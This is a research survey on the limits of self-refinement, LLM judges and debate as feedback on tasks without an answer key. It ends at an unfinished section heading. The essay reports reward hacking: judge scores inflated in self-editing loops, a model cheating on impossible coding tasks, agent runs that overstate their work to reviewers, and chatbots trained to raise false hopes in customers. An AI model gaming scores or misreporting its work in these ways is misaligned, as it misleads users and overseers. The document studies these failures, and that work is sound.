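# Limits of self-refinement, LLM judges and multi-agent debate as feedback on tasks without verifiable answers

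## Three kinds of model feedback, and two kinds of value they may miss

A large language model (LLM) is a program that learns to write text from a very large body of existing writing. To improve a model at some kind of work, its developers need feedback, meaning a score or criticism that separates good output from bad. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, the model writes many answers, each answer gets a score, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Feedback is useful even when nobody trains on it directly. In a 2025 essay on automating AI safety research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith pointed out that developers who can tell whether a model is doing a job well can keep changing things until it does.

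This feedback is easy to get on verifiable tasks, meaning tasks whose output a fixed procedure can check at once. For example, a unit test runs a piece of code on chosen inputs and compares the results with the right ones, and checking a maths problem with a known answer is even simpler. Training on such checks requires a clear ground truth, according to *RubricHub* (2026). Novels, research plans and advice on whether to leave a job have none. Yet *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 count that puts open-ended requests of this kind at 56.4% of the real use of language models.

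People can grade such work, but this is slow and expensive, and developers need thousands of grades during a training run. So they have turned to the models themselves, which can criticise drafts, score one another's answers and debate one another within seconds. This provides instant feedback, a score or criticism produced before anyone has used the work. Checking whether that feedback is any good requires an outcome measure, meaning a later or outside result such as an experiment, an exam or a citation count.

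### How the three methods work

Self-refinement needs only one model. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, had a model write a draft, criticise it and rewrite it, with no further training, and reported better scores on most of the seven tasks they tried. They compare this process to a person who types "Send me the data ASAP", sees that this is rude, and writes a politer request. The loop ends after a set number of rounds or when the model finds nothing more to fix. The criticism has to be specific and suggest a change. For a slow program that adds the numbers from 1 to N one at a time, a useful comment identifies the loop as the cause and proposes the formula N(N+1)/2.

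An LLM judge is a language model that scores an output or chooses the better of two. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) uses J(a) for a score of a single answer a, J(a, b) for a choice between two answers, and J(a, r) for a score of an answer given a reference answer r. Judge prompts are simple and have changed little since *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which had one prompt for choosing between two answers and another for rating an answer against a reference. A sample prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) tells the model that it is an expert evaluator and requests some reasoning, then a rating from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity.

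A single score is easy to collect but hard to interpret, since nothing defines what a 7 means. Motwani and colleagues argue that picking the better of two drafts is easier than placing one draft on a scale, and that it still gives a signal when absolute quality is unclear. To turn these choices into numbers, they compare each draft with every other draft for the same request and score it by the share of comparisons it wins. Eight drafts need 28 comparisons, so this method takes more computation than scoring each draft once.

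The third format breaks quality into parts. A rubric is a written list of criteria that the judge applies to an output. In the version that Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used for training, each criterion j has a weight w_j, and the judge answers yes (c_j = 1) or no (c_j = 0). The score is the weight of the criteria met, divided by the weight of them all:

score = (w_1c_1 + … + w_kc_k) / (w_1 + … + w_k)

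For a research proposal, the list might include a hypothesis that an experiment could refute (weight 1.0), a baseline for comparison (0.7), a budget (0.3) and no testing on the training data (0.9). A proposal that meets everything except the budget scores 2.6/2.9, or about 0.90. Gunjal and colleagues point out that a check against a known answer is the special case with a single criterion. The resemblance is only formal, because a unit test decides its criterion by running the code, whereas here a model decides each criterion by reading the proposal.

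The choice of rubric criteria matters a good deal. *QUEST* (2026), a project that trains models to write research reports, includes a strategic analysis of a folding iPhone among its open-ended tasks. The rubric has four dimensions (instruction following, comprehensiveness, readability and insight), with the largest weight, 0.34, on insight. None of them measures whether the analysis's predictions about the market came true.

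All these formats assume that judging is easier than making. Motwani and colleagues tested this by having a model write several drafts and pick the best, then checking whether its pick was better on average than a single draft. For short fiction it was, and the advantage grew with the number of drafts. But a stronger model, GPT-5.2, judged the quality of the drafts, so the result compares one instant judgement with another.

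Two very different methods are called debate. In multi-agent debate, the models cooperate. Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, gave the same question to several copies of one model, showed each copy the others' answers and told it to write an updated answer. They usually used three copies and two rounds. One problem asked for the total number of gems in a chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy's first solution was muddled and gave 225, while another copy gave the correct total of 595. After reading the other solution, the first copy changed its answer to 560, and a round later to 595.

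On grade-school maths, this procedure got 85% of answers right, against 77% for one copy alone and 81% for a majority vote without discussion. Du and colleagues had an answer key, so they could check whether the answers the copies agreed on were correct. Without a key, they could have observed only the agreement. The copies also tended to accept each other's answers readily, and prompts that made them less willing to do so led to longer debates and better answers.

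In adversarial debate, two models see a question, each state an answer, and take turns making short statements before a judge picks the winner. The debate is zero-sum. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it for questions too hard for a person to judge unaided. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday. One model proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second that an expedited passport takes only two weeks.

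The judge needs only the one line of argument that the opponents dispute, not the full list of considerations, much as a novice can tell who won a game of Go by counting the score. Debate therefore depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues call their central claim and leave to be tested by experiment.

### Worth that comes later, and worth that depends on other work

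People call tasks unverifiable for different reasons. A forecast has a right answer that isn't known yet. Much of a strategy memo is similar, since its predictions will prove right or wrong and the company will make or lose money. Such work has delayed value, which depends on what happens after someone uses the work and can't be observed before then.

Other work has emergent value, which it has only in combination with other works or with what people build on it. Waiting and looking at the piece again is not enough to judge this value. The eleventh story about a lighthouse keeper adds less to a magazine than the first did, though it may be just as well written. A piece of software is worth much more if other people build on it.

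Informed people will go on disagreeing about some questions indefinitely, as they do about many arguments in ethics and politics. No outcome measure will settle these questions. A model's score can at best match the views of some group of people, and one then has to say which group. Carlsmith observes, though, that analytic philosophers agree reasonably well about which work is good even though they disagree about the answers.

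All these problems can occur in one piece of work. Suppose a research group proposes to catch dishonest answers with a small classifier that reads a language model's internal signals. The proposal is well written and scores 0.90 on the rubric above. The group runs the experiment, and after three months the classifier does no better than chance on new questions. But to run it, the group had to write software that records and labels those signals quickly, and a second group working on a different problem needs that same software.

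Let S be the instant score, observed at time 0, and V the delayed value, observed at a later time T. This proposal has a high S, but its V depends on T. At three months the proposal is a failure, but at two years it may be one of the more useful things the group has done. A correlation between S and V is not enough to justify replacing V with S, and S can go wrong in three ways.

The simplest is a lack of information. At time 0, nobody, human or model, knew whether the classifier would work on new questions. Irving and colleagues illustrate this limit on debate with a covered coin. If nobody ever uncovers it, two debaters cannot usefully argue about whether it shows heads. More rounds of criticism do not supply the missing information either. A judge usually has some relevant knowledge, though. It may know that classifiers of this sort often fail on new data and mark the proposal down a little.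 How much such background knowledge helps will differ between fields, and we can determine this only with outcome measures.

S can also reward features that merely accompany V. In proposals that people write, a clear structure and a sensible baseline tend to go with careful thought, so a judge that rewards them will often be right. The link weakens once a model learns to produce those features for the sake of the score. Reward hacking means raising the score that training optimises without raising, or while lowering, the quality it stands for. (Carlsmith keeps the term for outright cheating, such as getting round a unit test, and uses sycophancy for output that plays to an evaluator's biases.)

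Motwani and colleagues trained a small model to write fiction against a fixed rubric. The training score climbed steadily almost to its ceiling, but the model's stories did not consistently improve as training went on when compared with the original model's. Verifiable tasks can have similar problems. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time.

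Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from April 2026, describes a similar problem in everyday use. Models are improving faster at making work look good than at making it good, especially where checking is hard. Using a second copy of the model as a reviewer helps on fairly simple tasks. On harder ones, runs that cheat and overstate their work may accomplish less and still look better to the reviewer, which can end up grading the write-up instead of the work. This is mostly one researcher's experience with two Claude models on unusually difficult tasks, so it is weak evidence of how common the problem is.

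The software that the second group needed brings out a different failure, because here V is not a property of the single item. Let C be the body of work that already exists, and W(C) its worth to the people who use it. What a new piece x adds is

V = W(C with x) − W(C)

V may be a year of another group's time if nobody else has such software, but it is close to nothing if someone released an equivalent last month. The proposal's text is the same in both cases, so a judge that reads only the text will give both the same S. A judge that also reads C might notice that the software already exists. But no document shows what C will contain in two years or who will need what.

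The same applies to evidence. Bowkis and colleagues worry about safety assessments that combine many studies with shared assumptions. Ten studies that rest on the same mistaken assumption provide little more evidence than one, though each may read as well as an independent study.

### Who relies on instant feedback, and the case of AI safety research

*Judging the Judges* (2026) describes model judges as the dominant way to evaluate models. Developers now also use them in training, where a score against a rubric replaces the pass or fail of a unit test. Motwani and colleagues say this is increasingly common for tasks such as planning and deep research, in which a model searches many sources and writes a long report. The drawback, according to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), is that training then depends strongly on the quality of the judge.

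Published benchmarks may hide part of that loss. The 2026 forum post *benchmarking real work* argues that hard-to-grade tasks seldom get into benchmarks, so benchmark results overstate how well models perform. Its evidence is the anecdotal observation that models seem to do worse when people grade the work by hand.

Safety work also relies on model judges. Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (2026) describes an overall measure of model behaviour used at Anthropic, in which one model tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a judge model evaluates the transcript. Leike, who works on alignment there, calls the measure very imperfect but the best available. Several groups also hope to automate much of alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, because human researchers may be too few and too slow to keep up with the risks if AI systems improve quickly.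 People or other models would then have to judge what the automated researchers produce.

Carlsmith sorts research by how it can be judged. Some work can be judged by a number, such as a model's error in predicting text. In what he calls normal science, in which he includes biology, physics and mathematics, experiments or proofs constrain what people can keep believing, and researchers have a good record of reaching agreement. When people judge conceptual research, they have neither kind of evidence and can only think and argue. His examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debate, and he also includes parts of alignment research, such as overall strategy and the analysis of threats that nobody can yet test.

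The distinction depends on how research can be checked, not on the kind of thinking it involves. Relativity was a major conceptual advance, but Carlsmith does not count it as conceptual research because observation and mathematics could test it. He does count futurism, because its questions have true answers but those answers come too late to help anyone judge the work. He is fairly optimistic about automating the alignment research that experiments can check, and would then use that research to find better ways of judging the rest.

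For now, this judging is hard even for people. Baig, Joren and Benton had ten safety researchers score model-written research proposals for *TASTE*, a 2026 benchmark. At first, two researchers preferred the same proposal in a pair only 53% of the time, barely above chance. Having researchers discuss proposals in pairs and keeping only strongly confident judgements raised this to 68%. On the final 92 pairs of proposals, which also had to differ widely in score, Baig and colleagues put expert accuracy at 77%. The best model they tested, Anthropic's Fable 5, reached 60%. Swapping the order of two proposals moved models' preferences by up to 25 percentage points. The labels are researchers' opinions of written proposals, not results of experiments, so a model that agreed with all of them would match a human S but might still be a poor guide to V.

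A more hopeful view is that much of what people call hard to check becomes easier to check later. Nobody can evaluate a strategy memo on the day it appears, but after six months its predictions have played out and the decisions based on it have gone well or badly. AI companies already receive some of this delayed feedback in complaints that arrive weeks after the advice, and a model could collect more by suggesting that the user come back in six weeks and report what worked.

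This seems right for forecasts and memos, and it is a reason not to treat everything without an answer key as a matter of taste. Training on such results is difficult, though, because, as Carlsmith notes, they are few and slow to arrive. Baig and colleagues tested five successive versions of Anthropic's Opus, all released within about a year, so a result that comes after six months will often be about a model that its developer has already replaced, though it can still help to train the successor. Some questions also take much longer than six months to settle. Even after two years, it may be no clearer whether a whole research agenda in alignment is any good.

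Leike is hopeful for a different reason. He reports little progress on hard tasks without clear criteria, despite considerable effort in 2025. But he thinks many areas of alignment research already have usable measures, and that for others one could write a rubric, optimise against it and revise it until it is hard to hack. This might well produce useful work, but someone would have to notice when the rubric stopped tracking quality, and they would need an outcome measure to do so.

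Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, doubt that alignment can safely wait for an outcome measure. They worry about tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong, not every task without clear criteria, since anyone can tell whether a picture shows a bus. In most sciences, later work corrects such errors. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the luminiferous aether, until Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905 forced them to give up the idea. An assessment that a new AI system is safe can also be checked against what the system does after its release, but if the assessment was too optimistic, the harm may come before anyone can correct it.

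## College essays rewritten by a model that also grades them

In self-refinement, the same model writes both the draft and the criticism, so the criticism has little independence from the draft. Researchers have compared such criticism with the views of human readers most carefully for college application essays.

### The loop and its first results

Madaan and colleagues write the procedure as three calls to a model M. Let x be the task, and let p_gen, p_fb and p_refine be prompts that each contain a few worked examples. The sign ‖ means that one text follows another.

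y_0 = M(p_gen ‖ x)

fb_t = M(p_fb ‖ x ‖ y_t)

y_(t+1) = M(p_refine ‖ x ‖ y_0 ‖ fb_0 ‖ … ‖ y_t ‖ fb_t)

The first line gives the initial draft, and the other two repeat for up to four rounds. Each rewriting prompt includes all earlier drafts and criticisms so that the model can avoid repeating a mistake.

One of the seven tasks was to reply in a conversation. The model scored each reply from 1 to 3 on ten qualities, such as relevance, safety and engagement. In a worked example, a reply to someone who likes table tennis gets 20 of 30 points because it is friendly but contains nothing about the game. The rewritten reply recommends beginner tutorials on YouTube.

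In the 2023 results for this task, the score with GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, rose from 25.4 to 74.6. These numbers are the two shares of a single comparison, in which a model judge saw the first draft and the refined reply side by side and chose the refined one about three times in four. (One appendix names GPT-4 as the judge and another names GPT-3.5, an older model.) People who compared 100 such pairs preferred the refined reply in 54 and the first draft in 16, and called the other 30 a tie.

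People also preferred the refined replies, though less strongly than the model judge did. Both judged the replies on the ten qualities that the loop had been trying to improve, and the loop had submitted whichever rewrite scored highest on them. The comparison covered only single replies, so it doesn't show whether the conversations went any better.

The same loop barely improved scores on grade-school maths. GPT-4 went from 92.9% to 93.1%, and GPT-3.5 stayed at 64.1%. The difficulty was finding the errors. For 94% of the problems, ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good. When Madaan and colleagues used the answer key to tell GPT-3.5 which of its answers were wrong, its score rose to 68.9%.

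Refinement can help on matters of fact as well as taste. When GPT-4 had to write a sentence containing 20 to 30 given words, which a program can check, its score rose from 15% to 45% with refinement. A missing word is easier to see than a wrong step in a calculation, which can look just like a right one. Madaan and colleagues also examined 35 failures in maths and in speeding up programs. The rewriting step was at fault in only 6% of them. In the rest, the criticism had put the error in the wrong place or proposed the wrong fix.

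### Scores that rose while the essays stopped improving

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had people grade every version of each essay, which shows how the scores change between the first draft and the last. They ran five rounds of judging and editing on each of 23 personal essays that students had written for college applications. The same model was both judge and author, first GPT-3.5 and then GPT-4. The judge gave marks from 1 to 10 for conventions (grammar and punctuation), depth, detail and style, added an overall mark, and wrote comments for the author to use.

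Pan and colleagues hired 23 native English speakers as human graders, all of whom had a humanities degree or taught the humanities, and first tested them on essays of known quality. Three of them graded each version using the model's rubric. No grader saw two versions of the same essay from the same run, so none could reward a version for following earlier advice.

With GPT-3.5, the judge and the people gave the original essays similar marks. The judge's marks then climbed and levelled off well above the human ones, which fell in the last round. The model's weights never changed, so this is reward hacking without any training. (A later section covers what happens when training does change the weights.)

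In one published example, a student describes leading a school choral speaking team whose members skip practice until he starts having lunch with them. The essay ends with a joke, "Oh, and did I mention that we got into the top 3?" The first rewrite mostly swapped words, changing "The wind was howling so loudly" to "The wind howled loudly", and the judge raised its mark for detail from 5 to 8. The judge's feedback then called for more reflection on leadership. The next rewrite added two sentences after the joke about trust and "an environment of motivation and collaboration", and the mark for depth rose from 7 to 9.

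The new ending spoils the joke, and a human reader might well mark it down. In the next round the author returned the text unchanged, but the judge lowered the score for detail from 9 to 7 and the score for depth from 9 to 8. Some of the variation in these scores is therefore noise.

To test whether GPT-3.5 is simply a generous grader, Pan and colleagues had a fresh copy of the model grade each version of the essays. This offline judge had not seen the earlier rounds, and its scores did not affect the editing. Its scores stayed close to those of the human graders, so the inflation came from the grader taking part in the loop.

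Pan and colleagues also varied how much of the history each role could see. When the author and the judge both saw one earlier round, the judge's marks drifted away from the human ones, and when both saw three, they drifted further. When one role saw one round and the other saw three, the gap between the judge's marks and the human ones was no longer statistically significant. The amount of history can't explain this, because the mismatched pairs had more of it than the pairs that saw one round each. Pan and colleagues suspect that a model reading the same history in both roles misreads the rubric the same way in each, so the author makes changes that the judge is bound to mark highly.

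The human marks kept rising along with GPT-3.5's only for conventions. For depth, detail and style, the human marks stopped rising after one round or fell towards the end. This fits the earlier results, since punctuation has rules and mistakes are visible on the page.

GPT-4 also marked its essays too high in the middle rounds, but the human marks for them rose later, so the two sets of marks did not move in opposite directions. Stronger models may be less prone to the problem, though two models from 2023 are limited evidence.

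Anyone running such a loop can take an easy precaution from this experiment and have a fresh copy of the model grade the final version. This makes the grade more accurate but doesn't improve the essay. The human graders, like the judge, applied a rubric on a first reading. Nobody measured whether the rewritten essays would have served their purpose of getting students into college.

### Telling the model what is missing

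Models have since become much better at reasoning, which might have made them better at criticising their own answers. *REFINEBENCH* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including essay questions from the California bar exam and Korean university papers. Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no questions, and an answer passes only if another model, GPT-4.1, answers yes to all of them.

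In the unaided condition, a model could revise its answer up to four times without hints. In the guided condition, it was told after each attempt which items it had missed. The table gives the percentage of answers that passed.

| Model | First answer | Fifth version, unaided | Fifth version, guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 94.7 |
| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 29.1 | 79.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 | 98.4 |
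| o3-mini | 19.5 | 18.7 | 98.2 |

Without guidance, scores for the 11 proprietary reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, changed by between −0.8 and +2.6 points. With guidance, nine of them ended above 90. Law was a partial exception to the poor unaided results, since Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points there.

The guided scores overstate the models' ability, because the checklists came largely from reference answers and a list of missed items reveals much of the marking scheme. In a more informative test, Gemini 2.5 Pro received the full checklist but wasn't told which items it had failed. It scored 75.8%, against 31.3% unaided. The model could evidently write most of what the examiners wanted and check its work against their list, but without the list it didn't know what they wanted.

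This makes the result less encouraging for work without an answer key. Lee and colleagues could supply the missing points because someone had already decided what a good answer contains. Nobody has such a list for a research plan or a novel, and any list someone wrote would be a guess about what will matter later.

All these models are now more than a year old, but work from 2026 suggests that the problem persists. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) put a wrong draft in the prompt, told the model to verify it, and asked for a new solution. On hard problems from a 2025 maths contest, accuracy fell from 87.5% to 81.7% for GPT-5 and from 94.2% to 90.4% for Gemini 3 Pro. On some other contests, these two models lost no accuracy. The small open model GPT-OSS-20B fell from 52% to 19%, and when it repeatedly revised its own solutions, it got worse with each round, while a vote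 among fresh attempts kept improving. Telling the models that the draft was wrong did not remove the effect, and their new solutions still resembled the draft in structure.

### Where repeated rewriting ends

If a model keeps revising one text, does the text keep changing? Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, had GPT-5.5 rewrite the abstracts of 50 machine-learning papers ten times each. They measured each round's editing by counting the single-character changes needed to turn one version into the next, and dividing by the length of the longer version. Call this d_t. With the model's usual randomness switched on, the average followed

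d_t ≈ 0.0585e^(−0.923t) + 0.007

The first term shrinks by about 60% each round, leaving a few changes to punctuation and phrasing. With randomness switched off, the first rewrite changed about 6% of an abstract. Every abstract reached a version that the model returned unchanged, after 2.6 rounds on average.

Wu and colleagues describe this as relaxation towards a text that the model prefers. Some of it may simply be due to their prompt, which told the model to leave a sentence alone if it was already optimal. Either way, we learn little about whether the text is good from the fact that the model stopped changing it.

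To find out whether the final text was better, they asked another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, to compare three versions of each of ten abstracts. It chose the tenth rewrite every time and gave it full marks for clarity, conciseness, style and fidelity to the technical content. The average mark for conciseness rose from 4.2 out of 5 for the first rewrite to 5.0 for the tenth. That is a large rise for versions that differ so little, so the marks are hard to trust, and no human read the abstracts for the experiment.

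*What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?* (Tan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) covers literary translation by nine models, including GPT-5.2, and includes evaluation by human readers. In direct comparisons, 98% of fluency preferences favored the refined version, but preferences on whether the translation kept the meaning were much more mixed.

An experiment with DeepSeek-V3 helps explain why. An ordinary request to improve a translation raised fluency by 2.6 points on a 100-point scale and lowered accuracy by 0.2, according to a model judge. When Tan and colleagues hid the original text and asked the model to polish the translation alone, fluency still rose by 2.0 points, but accuracy fell by 3.8. Much of the benefit of refinement apparently comes from making the text read well, which doesn't require checking it against anything. Tan and colleagues conclude that models pull a translation towards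 what they would have written themselves. Human editors instead look for errors and repair them.

This benefits someone who wants a readable novel, but in other fields the model's idea of a better text may conflict with the reader's. *Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions* (2026), a study of clinical notes, followed 183 notes through several rounds of revision. A model judge rated 176 of them more complete than before, and the average score across all 183 rose by 17.3 points. But the wording of 165 moved further from the reference notes. The judge's rubric rewarded listing every fact from the conversation with the patient, while the reference notes were more selective.

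Matching the reference wording is a crude measure, and a longer note might occasionally save a patient. But a clinician has to find the important fact quickly, and a judge that counts facts will never penalise a note for making that fact hard to find. Someone would have to watch clinicians use both versions to find out which works better.

### The argument that self-criticism adds no information

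There is also a general argument that self-criticism cannot tell anyone how a piece of work will turn out. It has three premises:

1. The model computes its criticism from the prompt, the draft, its own weights and the random numbers that it uses in choosing words.
2. All of these are fixed before anyone uses the work, and the random numbers have no connection with what happens afterwards.
3. Delayed value depends partly on what happens afterwards.

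It follows that the criticism cannot carry news of the events that will settle the work's value. Write F for the criticism, x for the prompt, y for the draft and θ for the weights, with V again the delayed value. Then

I(V; F | x, y, θ) = 0

Here I stands for mutual information, the amount by which learning F reduces uncertainty about V. The formula describes someone who already has the prompt, the draft and the weights and can work out everything they imply, so the criticism adds no information.

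Whether the choral speaking essay gets the student into college depends on who reads it and on the other applications in the pile, and no amount of criticism beforehand can reveal either. The criticism can still draw on general knowledge in the model's weights, such as the fact that admissions readers see a great many essays about leadership. The argument shows only that criticism can't add information the model lacks, however capable the model is.

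The first premise fails if the loop includes outside input, such as a web search, a test run of some code or a question to a reader. The feedback can then contain new information, but it is no longer self-criticism alone.

Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, make the stronger claim that without outside information, revision cannot reduce uncertainty about the right answer at all. To test this, they had five models and a group of paid non-experts answer questions, then look at an earlier answer and keep or change it. One task was to guess the rating, from 1 to 10, that accompanied a film review. Revision increased every model's error, by 5% to 29%, and reduced the average person's error by 18%. On multiple-choice maths questions, revision barely changed the models' results and improved people's by 6%.

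Part of the damage on film reviews came from the prompt, which asked the reviser to agree or disagree with the earlier rating. A more neutral prompt reduced the damage but did not eliminate it. People also had only the question and an earlier answer, yet they improved, which is a problem for the strong claim. A maths question already determines its answer, so someone who gets it wrong has failed to work out what the question implies, rather than lacked information. Another look can help with that. The models' failure on such questions therefore needs a different explanation.

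The best reply to the argument is that criticism can bring out what a model knows but did not use. The formula applies to someone who has already drawn every conclusion from the weights, and a model writing a first draft has not. *Beyond Output Critique* (Wan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) offers good evidence for this. Before revising, the models it tested first restated the problem as a general template listing its variables and constraints. Across five sets of puzzles and maths problems, this raised the average accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini from 73% to 78%, while one round of ordinary self-refinement lowered it to 70%.

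Neither condition gave the model new facts, so it must already have had the knowledge, and criticising the answer was a poor way to retrieve it. But Wan and colleagues chose problems on which the usual self-correction methods fail, so their comparison probably exaggerates how bad those methods are.

How much a model can recover also depends on whether it can tell where its work is weak. Tao and colleagues found that models changed their wrong answers to the maths questions 3 to 21 times as often as their right ones, which shows some ability to detect errors. For film ratings, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.6. If this holds more widely, models are worst at spotting their own errors on matters of judgement, where there is also no answer key to reveal them.

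### Models trained to revise

Most of these experiments used models that had no special training in revising prose. In *R2-Write*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to provide that training. They first measured how much a model gains from thinking before it answers. Thinking raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 20.9% to 67.3% on a maths contest, but raised its score on WritingBench, a set of writing tasks, only from 71.2 to 71.8. Models often checked their work and backtracked when thinking about maths, but mostly planned when thinking about writing.

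To change this, Liu and colleagues had one model write a draft and another criticise it against a rubric. The writer then restated the criticism as its own thoughts, with phrases such as "Wait, I found that...", and revised the draft. The researchers kept only the revisions that raised the critic's score, and trained Qwen3-8B on 3,000 of the resulting examples. They then used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model when a judge preferred its answer to a reference or rated the two equal. The model could also earn a reward for each reflection that identified a real problem, proposed a sensible change and led to that change in the final text.

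The trained model scored 83.8 on WritingBench, close behind GPT-5's 85.9. Another version, which was trained to copy a larger model's ordinary reasoning and then had reinforcement learning without the reward for reflections, scored 80.2. Learning to reflect and revise therefore accounts for only about 3.6 points of the 12-point gain.

These results weaken any claim that models cannot usefully revise their own work. They don't conflict with the argument about later events, because training changes the model's weights before it sees the task, in effect teaching it the critic's standards. Model judges supplied the training rewards and also scored the writing, so a higher score may partly reflect a closer match with what such judges score highly.

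The improvements were more convincing in research reports, where the model had source material to work from. About 35% of the helpful revisions there corrected facts or logic, including statements that contradicted the sources, compared with 20% on WritingBench. The model can find such contradictions by rereading its draft. If developers trained the critic on records of how earlier reports had fared, it could also learn which kinds tend to hold up. Liu and colleagues had no such records, and their critic did not learn from what readers later did with the work.

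## Shopping advice and tutoring, rated at the time and by later results

A critic that learned how earlier advice had turned out might judge new advice better. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of this idea on shopping chatbots. It started from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the common practice of training a model on people's ratings of its answers. People usually give these ratings at the end of a conversation, before acting on the advice. A customer who wrongly expects to like a new television gives the same high rating as one who is right, so a model can get high ratings by raising false hopes.

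### A chatbot that knows more than the customer

In the simulated marketplace, a shop offers three products of one kind, such as televisions or dishwashers. A table lists each product's price and eight features, with some features left unspecified. Only the chatbot has the full table, although in some versions the customer can see the prices. The customer has one firm requirement, such as 8K resolution, and may also want to pay as little as possible. The customer asks the chatbot questions, then buys one product or nothing.

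Liang and colleagues score the decision by its true utility, U:

- U = 0 if the customer buys nothing
- U = −1 if the product fails the requirement
- U = (lowest price of any product that meets the requirement) / (price paid) otherwise

In one example, the customer needs an 8K television. Televisions A and C both have 8K resolution, and A costs $1,860 while C costs $1,438. Television B costs $1,010, but its resolution isn't listed. Buying C scores 1,438/1,438 = 1. Buying A scores 1,438/1,860, or about 0.77, because the customer has overpaid. Buying B scores −1 if an unlisted resolution counts as a failure. A chatbot that had learned from immediate ratings recommended B as the cheapest 8K set, and the customer bought it.

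The training used a language model, Llama-3.1-70B, in place of human customers. It simulated a customer who visited two shops, decided what to buy and chose the shop with the better service. Liang and colleagues collected 11,000 of these preference pairs for each kind of advice, using 10,000 to train small chatbots and 1,000 for validation. They also gave ten of the scenarios to people, with 30 participants on each. The model chose the same shop as the majority in all ten, and its purchases matched people's 95% of the time. Ten scenarios is a small sample, but the model seems to have judged these conversations about as well as people did.

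With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose throughout training while true utility fell. For a chatbot based on Llama-2-7B, average satisfaction ended at 0.97 and average utility at −0.71, on a scale from −1 to 1. On average, customers would have been better off buying nothing. Utility is negative only when a customer buys a product that fails the requirement, so at least 71% of customers must have done so.

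### Feedback after a simulated purchase

Liang and colleagues then changed when the evaluator gave its feedback. In their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), a language model first simulates what happens after the purchase, for example that the new television does not have 8K resolution. The evaluator sees this outcome before comparing the two shops. With this method, the same chatbot reached an average utility of +0.18 and an average satisfaction of 0.41. That is still far below the maximum of 1, but customers were on average better off than if they had bought nothing. Restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses showed the same pattern.

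To explain the difference, Liang and colleagues distinguish two ways of estimating what advice is worth. Let s be a possible state of the world, such as B having 8K resolution, and U(s) the customer's expected utility in that state. Then

foresight value = Σ b(s)U(s)

hindsight value = Σ P(s)U(s)

where b(s) is the probability that the customer gives to s after the conversation, and P(s) is the probability that the simulator gives to it.

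Suppose the chatbot has convinced the customer that B is 95% likely to have 8K resolution. Buying B scores 1 if it does, because B is then the cheapest adequate set, and −1 if it doesn't. The foresight value of buying B is therefore 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.90. If a simulator's estimate of that probability is 5%, the hindsight value is −0.90. A stronger claim from the chatbot would raise the foresight value but not the hindsight value, because the simulator's estimate of the television's features doesn't depend on the conversation. The chatbot can improve the hindsight value only by getting the customer to buy a better television.

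This is why a simulated outcome can still improve the feedback. The simulator will make mistakes, but the advice being evaluated doesn't cause them. When Liang and colleagues replaced the large simulator with Llama-2-7B, the small model the chatbot was based on, average utility was still +0.12.

This protection is incomplete, though. Training doesn't reward a chatbot for lying about a product if the lie can't affect the simulated outcome, but it can still reward the chatbot for steering customers towards products that the simulator overrates. If the simulator wrongly treated every expensive television as an 8K set, training would reward the chatbot for selling expensive televisions. More training would presumably make this worse.

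Liang and colleagues tested the results on 200 people. Each person shopped in one of ten scenarios with one of two chatbots based on Llama-3-8B. The participants then rated the service, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, rated the service again, and chose whether to keep the product.

| | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained on simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
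| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who had only the first row would have seen no reason to prefer the second chatbot. The ratings also became less informative, a typical effect of reward hacking. People who gave the second chatbot higher immediate ratings tended to have made better purchases, but Liang and colleagues found no significant correlation for the first. The participants were spending imaginary money, and real buyers might have asked more questions before trusting the chatbot.

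The problem with immediate feedback was that the evaluator gave it too early, without knowing what the customer had actually bought. Using a language model as the evaluator was not the cause, because the same model supplied the preferences under both kinds of training. People in the same position made the same mistake.

### What the simulator has to know

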